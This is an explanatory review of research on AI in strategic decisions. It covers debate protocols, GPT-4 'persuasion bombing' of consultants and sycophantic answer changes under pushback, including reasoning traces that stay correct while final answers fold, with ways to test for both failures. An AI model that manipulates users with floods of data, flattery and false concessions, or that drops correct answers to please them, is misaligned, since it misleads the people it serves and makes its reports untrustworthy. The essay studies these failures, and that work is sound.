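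Using another AI as the judge was less reliable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance.

### Where debate goes wrong

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether the way an AI argues can sway the judge. They had AIs debate which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story, then rewrote one side's arguments in a style designed to exploit a common bias. Both sides still had to stick to the facts of the story. Among 369 people, the change in style moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the new style already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in an ordinary debate.

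The order of the speakers had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two orders were about equally common, judges were right only slightly more than half the time overall, although the researchers had chosen innocent suspects whom many readers would blame. A strategy tool that always puts the case for the plan above the case against it could have a similar bias. It would be easy to show half of the directors the opposite order.

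Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used the manipulative style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants who explained their decision by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Perhaps careful readers both notice the physical evidence and reach the right verdict, so telling people to look for it might help less than this difference suggests. It would still be sensible for the board to ask whether each side has sales records or only a story about why shoppers will come.

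Debate may also become less effective as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four ways for a weaker supervisor to oversee a stronger AI. Debate did best, but all four worked less often as the gap in ability grew.

Judges in these experiments chose between two answers, one of which was right. A company debating whether to lease ten sites or stay at home could do better than either by finding a franchise partner. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, so the head of strategy should give both sides the loyalty-card records before the debate begins.

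### Which information do experts use?

All these experiments treat the AI's answer as something to accept or reject. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too narrow, because experts can use information from an AI without adopting its conclusion. They call each piece of this information a reasoning cue.

Researchers studied doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Like strategists, these doctors have to choose between plans when they can't know which is best. Developers have built AI systems that recommend sepsis treatments and perform well in tests, but hospitals haven't adopted them, partly because the systems don't fit how doctors make decisions.

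Sivaraman and colleagues designed eight cues, including unusual features of the patient's case, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and a recommended plan. In one prototype, the doctor selects a plan and sees the predicted risk that the patient will need another drug. The researchers interviewed and observed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 doctors to think aloud while using the cues on difficult cases.

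Some cues helped the doctors resolve contradictions in the case, some made them consider alternatives, and others led them to prefer a particular plan. Doctors valued a cue when it concerned a part of the decision where they needed help, suited what they were trying to do at that moment, and added to what they already knew. This fits a common complaint that medical alerts often warn doctors about patients they are already worried about. The study covers how doctors reasoned and what they found useful, so it can't show which cues led to better treatment.

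For the grocery chain, an unusual feature might be "Three of your border stores get a third of their sales from foreign customers". A similar prototype would let the head of strategy choose two, five or ten sites and see how the risk of missing the five-year payback limit changes. Neither cue recommends anything, but the first includes the fact that a persuasive case for ten sites would be most likely to leave out.

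## What does an AI do when its user pushes back?

Suppose the AI expects the new stores to sell €40 million a year and counts all of it as additional sales. The head of strategy types, "I don't think that's right. Half of these people already shop at our border stores." The AI should check the loyalty-card records and lower the figure to €20 million. Instead, it might keep producing tables to support €40 million until the head of strategy gives up. In another case, it might drop a correct figure only because the head of strategy sounded doubtful.

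### Consultants question GPT-4's advice

*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes a study of AI that doesn't back down when users challenge it. Steven Randazzo and colleagues followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to validate advice from GPT-4. The employees had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

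When the consultants asked for justification or disagreed, GPT-4 tended to repeat its recommendation and argue harder for it. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and describe three stages:

1. **More data.** GPT-4 added statistics and other information that supported its original conclusion. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, it produced large volumes of data and analysis that nobody had requested.
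2. **Apology and flattery.** If the consultant pressed further, GPT-4 apologised, complimented them and assured them of its effort, but still kept its conclusion.
3. **A wider range of appeals.** If the questions continued, GPT-4 combined claims about its credibility, more logical argument and attempts to build rapport, such as writing "we" as though it were a colleague.

Some of these replies looked like concessions. GPT-4 told one consultant, "You are correct in your assessment". In another reply, it apologised for the confusion, then said the consultant had apparently not provided any financial data.

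Other accounts give a different number of participants. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) attributes the finding to a study of 244 BCG consultants. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, the 244 used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's three brands should receive investment. The 72 are probably the members of this group who tried to validate GPT-4's output. Fortune (2026) reports nearly 5,000 interactions for all 244, so most of the 4,339 prompts may also have come from the larger group. If the 72 had written them all, they would have averaged about 60 each. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026) gives a third figure, 758, for the number of consultants in a wider randomised trial at BCG.

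### Did the persuasion work?

Persuasion bombing matters most if it changes what people decide, but Walsh reports no measurement of that. The researchers could have measured it, because they scored whether each consultant's memo recommended the right brand. Randazzo says people end up persuaded, or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, but the article doesn't include a count of how many did.

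It is also unclear how often GPT-4 was wrong to stand firm. Walsh says it defended some wrong suggestions. When a suggestion was right, however, adding evidence for it was reasonable. Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, similarly says that a business student might defend an approach against a professor's judgement. Downes doubts that the task had a correct answer, although the researchers marked the recommendations as right or wrong. Downes also objects that GPT-4 is a model from 2023. This criticism is stronger, because newer models may respond quite differently.

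The evidence for the later stages may come from few conversations. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells courses on checking AI output, says there were 132 validation attempts. That would be fewer than two per consultant, so few consultants can have reached the third stage unless one attempt could include several exchanges.

The researchers blame the way companies design these systems. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the logic of systems like GPT-4 is "designed for adoption and stickiness". The transcripts can't confirm this, because they show what GPT-4 wrote but not which part of its training led to it. Other researchers explain the opposite behaviour, sycophancy, in a similar way. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work that traces it partly to training on human preferences, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them. If designing a model to please users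 can lead it either to give in or to hold out, this explanation doesn't help us predict which it will do.

There is better evidence that the first stage, more data, could sway people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, largely because they supplied more information more quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Consultants checking a business case may be harder to persuade than these participants, but the result suggests that the volume of an AI's replies could win over a user who keeps asking for justification.

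### When the AI gives in

A model can also fail by agreeing too easily. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an older test in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks when asked only "are you sure?" Some of the first answers were wrong, so that figure doesn't show whether the changes were mistakes.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, November 2026) counted both kinds of change. The experiment tested four small open-weight models, three Qwen3 models and OLMo-2, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge. After each answer, the models received the same message: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They wrote a reply and then gave a final answer. Lee limited some replies to 96 or 256 tokens and allowed up to 1,024 in others.

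| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
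| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

With longer replies, the Qwen models corrected far more of their mistakes, and their overall accuracy rose significantly. Lee had switched off their separate thinking mode, so they could work through the question again only in the reply. The changes in OLMo-2's accuracy could be due to chance.

OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its longer replies to the MMLU questions with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but it abandoned only about a fifth of its correct answers. An apology is therefore weak evidence that the answer has changed. The head of strategy would learn more by comparing the new sales figure with the old one.

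Whether pushback helps also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* is the share of right answers that it drops, the change in accuracy is:

(1 − a) × c − a × k

With long replies, Qwen3-4B answers 66% of questions correctly before the user pushes back. Out of 1,000 questions, it then corrects about 147 of its 340 wrong answers and drops about 90 of its 660 right ones, for a net gain of 57. Pushback improves accuracy only when the initial accuracy, *a*, is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it drops. That threshold is about 76% here.

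The rule matters more for better models because they have more right answers that could be changed to wrong ones. Suppose 90 of the AI's 100 figures for the border plan are right, and the head of strategy asks "Are you sure?" about every one. If the AI responded at the same rates as Qwen3-4B, it would correct about four wrong figures and make about 12 right ones wrong, so the plan would go from ten errors to 18. To break even, the AI would have to correct wrong figures at nine times the rate at which it made right ones wrong.

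A leading model may well manage that, because Lee tested models far smaller than the ones a strategy team would use. But capability alone may not solve the problem. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested models with both corrective and misleading arguments, and reports "a concerning trend" towards sycophancy in newer models.

Reasoning models can also give in without changing their reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) repeatedly pressured models over eight turns. In the models strongest at reasoning, the most common failure was that the trace stayed correct throughout but the final answer became wrong. For example, an AI might still calculate €20 million in additional sales in its trace but answer with the €40 million that the chief executive kept insisting on. Someone using DeepSeek could notice the mismatch by reading the trace, and a tool could check for it automatically.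 Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would see at most a summary of the trace.

### One test for both failures

An AI should change its answer when the user's objection is good and keep it when the objection is bad. Stubborn and sycophantic models both fail this test. The table applies it to two objections from the grocery chain.

| | The AI changes its answer | The AI keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
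| Good objection: "Half of these people already shop at our border stores." The loyalty-card records confirm it. | Justified correction: the AI lowers additional sales from €40 million to €20 million. | Unjustified persistence: the AI keeps €40 million and adds three tables about foreign shoppers. |
| Bad objection: "Suppliers won't charge us more over there." Their written quotes are 6% higher. | Sycophancy: the AI removes the 6% from its costs. | Justified persistence: the AI keeps the 6% and points to the quotes. |

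Persuasion bombing could appear in either box on the right, because a model can use the same tactics to defend a correct answer as a wrong one. Randazzo and colleagues could tell which box a reply belongs in only by separating the exchanges where the consultant was correct from those where GPT-4 was.

Measuring only one row rewards the wrong behaviour, because a model that always gave in would score perfectly on good objections and one that never did would score perfectly on bad ones. Fixing one failure can also easily cause the other, as Lee showed by changing Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it hold its position. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, this cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Overall accuracy stayed the same.

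Some tests of sycophancy blur the distinction between giving in to pressure and correcting a mistake. *FIGS* (2026) criticises a benchmark called SycEval because its overall sycophancy rate includes every change between a right and a wrong answer, even when a model corrects a mistake after a valid challenge. SycEval also reports the two directions separately, calling a change from right to wrong "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive". Only the regressive rate measures the failure that would hurt the grocery chain.

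The head of strategy could run a small version of the test before relying on an AI. The finance team would pick 20 of the AI's figures that the team has already checked, ten right and ten wrong. It would object to the wrong ones with real evidence and to the right ones with a plausible but false reason, then count how many figures the AI changed in each group. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a way to produce such objections in bulk. A language model writes an argument for the correct answer when the first answer was wrong, and convincing but invented support for a wrong answer when the first answer was right.

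The team should also vary who appears to be objecting. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) did this in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, across 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. They varied both the price suggested to the models and the credibility of the person or organisation it supposedly came from, starting with an intern. If the grocery chain's AI rejects a bad argument from an intern but accepts the same argument from the chief executive, it is responding to rank.

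The test works only for objections that someone can check against facts. If the owners object to the payback period, the AI should treat that as a constraint.

### Checking outside the chat

Randazzo and colleagues advise people to check facts outside the conversation with the AI. That should help with both failures, because a supplier's written quote, for example, doesn't change with the AI's arguments or the user's wishes. Walsh reports no test of this or the team's other recommendations.

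*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, provides some indirect evidence from the larger group of 244 consultants. The 14% who did the core analysis themselves and used GPT-4 only for specific help made the most accurate recommendations. One of them asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Validating and pushing back in the chat were typical of the 60% who worked with GPT-4 at every stage. But the consultants chose their own way of working, so the more accurate group may have been better at the task to begin with.

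Checking figures outside the chat also takes time, so the head of strategy should start with those that could reverse the recommendation, such as the share of sales taken from the existing stores.

### A separate critic model

The researchers also recommend "judge agents", AI systems whose only task is to criticise another AI's output. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, argue that a separate critic can challenge a claim without getting drawn into the original conversation. Their example is Scout, a commercial platform with competing AI agents, voting records and a dedicated critic, but they give no figures on whether it catches more errors.

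A critic would probably catch some mistakes, since the models Park and colleagues tested found many of the flaws in an AI's reasoning, though missing steps were the hardest to find. But without the loyalty-card records, a critic could only raise the possibility that the new stores would take sales from the old ones, not estimate how much.

A critic that runs on a second company's model wouldn't be fully independent, because it would probably share the strategic preferences that Romasanta and colleagues found. A specific objection that someone can check is therefore more useful than the critic's approval.

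The critic's response probably also depends on what it reads. The full conversation includes the apologies, the extra tables and every hint about what the user wants, so the head of strategy could instead give the critic only the plan, the underlying data and a question such as "Which of these figures would reverse the recommendation if it were wrong?" The original model could then respond to the critic's objections, but a person should check the disputed facts, because either model might wrongly accept the other's argument.

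### Neutral wording

Neutral wording could mean changing what the AI writes or what the user writes. Randazzo and colleagues suggest asking the AI for neutral, academic answers instead of confident, narrative ones. The best support for this comes from Park and colleagues, whose participants reported fewer errors when an AI's reasoning sounded confident. That makes a plainer style sensible for the reader, but it doesn't show that the model would handle objections better.

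Lee tried something closer to that by telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. The instruction had no measurable effect. With it, the model dropped 7.3% of its right answers and corrected 14.2% of its wrong ones. Without it, the figures were 7.9% and 13.4%. These were 96-token replies from a small model, so a larger model might follow the instruction better.

Changing the user's wording seems more promising. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites research in which phrasing a user's input as a question rather than an assertion substantially changed how sycophantic models appeared. The head of strategy could replace "I'm sure half of these sales come from our own stores" with "What share of these sales would come from our existing stores? The loyalty-card records are attached." This gives the AI records to check without revealing which answer the user wants.

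Shorter replies might also protect users, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came from the quantity of information. But in Lee's experiment, short replies were too short for models to find their mistakes. A reasoning model could avoid this conflict by working at length in its trace and then showing the user only the revised figure, the reason for the change and the source.

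### A fresh session

Ferrazzi and Smith recommend checking important work in a different session, but they cite no experiment comparing this with continuing the same chat. The idea is plausible because a new session contains none of the earlier argument. It also omits any old figures in the earlier chat's hidden reasoning, provided the user has turned off any memory feature that carries information between chats.

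A fresh session still uses the same model, so getting "lease ten sites" a second time adds little evidence for that plan. The user can also pressure the AI again by revealing a preference. Saying "My colleague wants ten sites, but I have doubts" encourages the AI to agree with the doubts. The head of strategy would do better to present the ten-site and two-site plans with the same data, without saying who prefers which, and then repeat the comparison in another session with the order reversed.

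## Do strategists decide better with these tools?

Even if an AI accepts every good objection and rejects every bad one, its user may still choose the wrong strategy. To learn whether people decide better with AI, researchers have to give them a strategic problem, let only some of them use AI, and judge the results. Judging them is hard because few real strategic problems have a known right answer. Researchers can ask experts to rate written strategies, set a case with a right answer, or collect forecasts and later check them against what happened, though a good forecast is only part of a good decision.

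### How Aristotle works

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) describes Aristotle, an AI system designed for strategy. It follows an approach in which managers write down a "theory of value", a causal account of how a business will make money, and then test it. For the border plan, the theory might be that foreign shoppers will come weekly instead of monthly once they have a store in their own town, and that their extra spending will cover the higher rents. The theory would not include details such as opening hours and staffing.

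The full system has ten assistants, which work on three parts of the job:

1. **The problem.** One assistant checks that the question suits the method, and another helps the user to improve it.
2. **The theory.** Four assistants suggest theories, draw their causes and effects as a graph, coach the user and check the logic.
3. **The evaluation.** Four assistants help the user to put probabilities on parts of the graph, estimate what the theory is worth, test its assumptions and compare it with rival theories.

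A program called an orchestrator sends each message to a suitable assistant. The designers wanted Aristotle to be a "copilot", so the manager still makes the decision.

For the grocery chain, the graph would include an arrow from "new stores open" to "total sales rise". The head of strategy would have to estimate how likely that is, and the assistant for testing assumptions might suggest checking where the foreign shoppers shop now. That check could reveal the sales that the border stores would lose.

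However, the researchers tested a much smaller version of Aristotle. It had an orchestrator, an assistant that suggested theories and a coach that explained and guided. It lacked the assistants for checking logic, testing assumptions and comparing theories, which are the parts most likely to challenge a manager's thinking.

### The trial with 976 managers

In December 2024, the researchers recruited managers in the United States and Britain through Prolific, an online research platform. The managers had to plan a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. The trial worked like this:

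1. Everyone watched a three-minute video about theories of value.
2. Each manager wrote a theory of at least 250 words without help, estimated its chance of success from 0 to 100%, and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.
3. The researchers randomly assigned managers to revise their theories alone, with GPT-4o, or with the three-assistant version of Aristotle, which also ran on GPT-4o.
4. The managers gave new estimates. Two experts rated the theories from before and after the revision on a five-point scale, without knowing who had used AI. They considered novelty, feasibility, environmental impact and financial value.

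The researchers dropped 373 people who failed checks on their attention, consistency or understanding, which left 976. The table shows how much more each AI group changed than the group without AI. An asterisk marks differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Managers and measure | Plain GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| **All 976** | | |
| Quality, rated by experts (1–5) | +0.26* | −0.03 |
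| Own estimate of success (percentage points) | +1.7 | +3.3* |
| Own confidence (1–7) | +0.21* | +0.23* |
| **184 with ten or more years of managerial experience** | | |
| Quality | +0.20 | +0.42* |
| Estimate of success | +0.8 | +4.0 |
| Confidence | +0.23 | +0.39* |
| **113 with PhDs** | | |
| Quality | +0.55 | +0.16 |
| Estimate of success | +4.7* | +8.4* |
| Confidence | +0.12 | −0.06 |

On average, plain GPT-4o helped managers write slightly better theories, while Aristotle made its users more optimistic without improving their theories. Critics of dialectical interfaces fear this outcome.

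Much of the optimism did not come from AI, though. Managers initially gave their start-ups a 63% chance of success on average, which seems high for such an ambitious goal. Those who revised alone raised their estimates by about 5 points. Without a comparison group, the full rise of more than 8 points among Aristotle users would have looked like the tool's effect. Average confidence across all three groups barely changed, so the AI groups' advantage in confidence probably reflects a small drop among people who worked alone.

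The researchers deliberately made it hard for Aristotle to succeed, arguing that a positive result would then be more convincing. They chose a fairly simple problem, recruited participants online and removed most of the assistants. But the first two conditions applied equally to plain GPT-4o, which still improved quality, so of the three, only the missing assistants could explain why Aristotle did worse.

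### Experienced managers and people with PhDs

The researchers conclude that Aristotle suits some users better than others. Experienced managers wrote better theories with it. People with PhDs became much more optimistic but did not write significantly better theories, a pattern the researchers call a possible "expertise trap".

A manager who has opened 30 stores can probably tell which links in a causal story are weak, but someone with academic training and little business experience may find the same story convincing because it looks like a proper theory.

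The evidence is thin, however. Participants were split across three groups, so only about 60 of the 184 experienced managers and 38 of the 113 PhDs would have used Aristotle. Given the standard errors, Aristotle's effect on quality could plausibly range from almost nothing to a gain of about 0.8 points for experienced managers, and from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 0.6 for PhDs. These ranges overlap so much that managers and PhDs may have benefited equally.

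It is also unclear whether Aristotle helps experienced managers more than plain GPT-4o does. Their gain was 0.42 with Aristotle and 0.20 with plain GPT-4o. The 0.22 difference is only about half the margin of error on either figure, so it could easily be due to chance. PhDs' estimated gain with plain GPT-4o was even larger than either, at 0.55, but it wasn't statistically significant.

If Aristotle did help experienced managers, it probably slightly harmed others. The average effect across all 976 managers was about zero, so a gain of 0.42 for 184 of them implies a loss of roughly 0.14 for the remaining 792. A company that gave Aristotle to its whole planning department could therefore get no overall improvement.

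The researchers' claim in their abstract that experienced managers improved "without confidence inflation" is harder to accept. These managers' confidence rose by 0.39 points more than that of similar managers without AI, a statistically significant difference. PhDs using Aristotle showed no such rise. Their supposed overconfidence appears only in their estimates of success, which rose by 8.4 points, compared with 4.0 for experienced managers. The researchers may mean that the experienced managers earned their extra confidence by writing better theories. That is a reasonable interpretation, but it doesn't mean that their confidence didn't rise.

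### What the managers saw on the screen

Both AI groups saw the same chat window, and the researchers called the AI "Aristotle" for both, so the trial compared the underlying systems, not different interfaces. This was a sensible way to stop people's expectations from affecting the results. But neither group could open the causal graph, switch off an assumption or see which assistant had replied, so we can learn little from the trial about visible controls like those in Hippo, Vis-CoT or Criticality.

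The conversations were also short. Participants sent an average of 2.1 messages, and 39% sent only one. A manager who types "improve my theory" and pastes in the reply has used Aristotle without debating the theory.

The researchers looked through the messages for an explanation of the subgroup results. Among PhDs, 64% of those with Aristotle sent only one message, compared with 34% of those with plain GPT-4o. The PhDs with Aristotle also handed over the whole task more often. This could explain why their theories didn't improve much. However, requests to evaluate or refine a theory made up the same share of messages, 36%, among PhDs using Aristotle as among experienced managers using it. The researchers describe this share as low for PhDs and high for managers because they compare it with different baselines (41% for PhDs and 26% for managers). So experienced managers didn't clearly use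 Aristotle more critically than PhDs did.

The quality ratings are another weak point. The experts' ratings of quality closely tracked their estimates of success (a correlation of 0.92), so the experts may have formed one overall impression of each theory. Two AI models that rated the same theories agreed only slightly with the experts on exact scores and somewhat more on which theories were good, average or poor. Nobody founded any of the start-ups, so we can't tell whether the experts' or the models' ratings were more accurate.

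### Consultants and a wrong answer from GPT-4

An earlier experiment did include a task with a right answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports the 2023 trial at Boston Consulting Group, in which 758 consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in using it. The later study of "persuasion bombing" drew on the GPT-4 users in one half of this trial.

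In that half of the trial, 373 consultants had to choose which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in interviews with company insiders changed the answer. The researchers had designed and tested the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong unless the user gave it a lot of guidance.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
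| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants who used GPT-4 finished sooner and argued more coherently than those without it, but they were wrong more often. Training in writing prompts may have lowered accuracy further, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. Perhaps the trained consultants expected better answers and spent less time on the interviews.

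We can't use this case to estimate how often AI harms strategic decisions, because the researchers picked one that GPT-4 would get wrong. A current model may well notice the details in the interviews. But even a much better model can't use information it never receives. If nobody uploads the grocery chain's loyalty-card records, the model has to work from the market report, which may seem as complete as the consultants' spreadsheet.

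The coherence scores matter more for judging other experiments. The graders didn't know which brand was right, and they scored GPT-4 users higher even among consultants who had chosen the wrong one, by 1.4 to 1.8 points after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Well-written arguments may also have influenced the experts who rated theories in the Aristotle trial and the raters who preferred the rationales that 13 people wrote with Criticality. The Aristotle experts had specific criteria to apply, but a fluent account of how a start-up will make money can still make the start-up seem more feasible.

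The other 385 consultants did 18 tasks that were easier for GPT-4, such as inventing a shoe for a neglected market, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The average quality score was 4.4 out of 10 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and training. GPT-4 users also completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Shoe design specialists who later graded the answers found larger gains in quality. Consultants who had done worse on a practice task gained the most, though the stronger ones also improved.

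Strategy work includes both kinds of task. For the border plan, GPT-4 would probably have helped to list ways to enter the market or draft the board paper. Choosing between ten sites and none is closer to the brand case, because one fact outside the main dataset can reverse the answer. The consultants found it hard to tell the two kinds of task apart, even in work they did every day.

### Executives forecast a share price

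Without AI, colleagues would usually discuss a company's plan, so comparing AI with that discussion is also useful. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia.

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw a chart of a stock's recent price and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and let them revise their forecasts. The ChatGPT users raised theirs by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate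 than their original ones, while the discussion groups' revised forecasts proved more accurate.

ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, while people who talked to colleagues became less likely to. The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence, but this is a rough measure, since someone might copy "$141.50" from a ChatGPT reply without feeling sure of it.

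The accuracy result depends on Nvidia's share price in a single month. If the price had jumped, the ChatGPT users, who were more optimistic, would probably have been more accurate. A few hundred forecasts of the same price are enough to establish reliably that ChatGPT users became more optimistic, but not whether consulting ChatGPT usually makes forecasts worse. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also had no live market data.

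Other research makes the finding of optimism more plausible. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models forecasting returns put too much weight on recent trends, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. If sales to foreign shoppers at the grocery chain's border stores have grown for three years, an AI might assume that they will keep growing. The head of strategy could ask for a forecast in which growth stops and check whether the ten sites would still pay back in time.

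Çelebi passes on a suggestion to ask an AI for a first assessment and then debate it as a team. The experiment did not test this combination. The discussion might correct the AI's optimism, or one confident forecast from the AI might make everyone's estimates more alike before the discussion starts. The board could reduce that risk by having directors write down their own forecasts before they see the AI's.

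### AI as a judge of strategies

An AI can compare existing plans instead of helping a manager write one. The head of strategy could ask it to rank leasing, buying a competitor, franchising and staying out. Several studies have checked how well models do this.

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) reports that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. The data came from a leading start-up accelerator and a start-up competition.

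Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, compared how AI models and human experts ranked business models, using 60 written by an AI and 60 that people had entered in a competition. They found that individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased. When they combined many evaluations from different AI models, roles and prompts, the rankings tended to resemble the experts'.

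Asking the AI once for the best of four options is therefore a poor method for the grocery chain. Four options make six pairs, and presenting each pair in both orders makes 12 comparisons. Running each comparison five times gives 60 short answers, which the head of strategy can combine into a ranking. If leasing beats franchising only when the AI reads about leasing first, the order may be causing the result.

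Combining answers removes random variation but not a preference that all the answers share. Romasanta and colleagues found shared preferences in the strategic advice of seven models. Agreement with experts is also a limited test, because the experts may be wrong. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* therefore compared the answers of both models and experts with what happened.

The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. All had started after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the results. The models predicted which project in each pair would raise more money, comparing every pair in both orders for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers compared projects using the same information, and three investors with MBAs ranked all 30.

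The researchers then scored each ranking on how closely it matched the real one, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match. People scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several leading models scored above 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. It put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. Neither averaging many people's forecasts nor combining human and model forecasts beat the best model.

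This is the strongest evidence that an AI can judge business prospects better than managers can, and companies have released better models since. But nobody knew before the tournament which model would win, and a company choosing in advance might pick a weaker one. It would therefore be fairer to compare the human-AI teams with a typical leading model.

Raising money on Kickstarter also takes weeks, and a project that raises a lot can still lose money later. Felipe Csaszar, who worked on the tournament, told Smelser that strategy, unlike chess, has no recognised champion for AI to beat, and that the researchers were not claiming AI had reached its "chess moment".

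Using an AI that predicts well doesn't necessarily improve people's own predictions. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* cites an experiment by Kanis and colleagues (2026), in which using a language model substantially changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic decision but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate, especially when they were short of time. A tool could therefore help the head of strategy list twice as many considerations without improving the sales forecast.

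### People and AI against the better of the two

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't doesn't show whether the AI would do better alone. The Aristotle trial had no AI-only group, so we don't know whether GPT-4o would have written better theories by itself than managers wrote with its help.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. Most of the AI systems were older kinds that don't generate text. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results. The version of 26 October 2026 includes 420 papers.

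Both studies report Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of −0.35 means one group averaged 3.5 points lower than the other.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

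AI usually helps people, but people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. The comparison with the better of the two in the 2026 analysis rests on only 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't test the AI by itself. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the loss to −0.20, which is still significant. The gain over people alone may be somewhat overestimated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains.

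This doesn't always happen when people work with AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among experiments from 2022 and 2023. Results also varied widely between experiments. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who answered questions with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o did alone. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't simply copying its answers. Working alone, Llama-3.1-8B did far worse than GPT-4o, but the gap was much smaller when people used the models. A model's score when working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how useful it will be to a team.

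In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = +0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team. In identifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and both together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and both together 69%. People who are good at a task can probably also tell when the AI has made a mistake.

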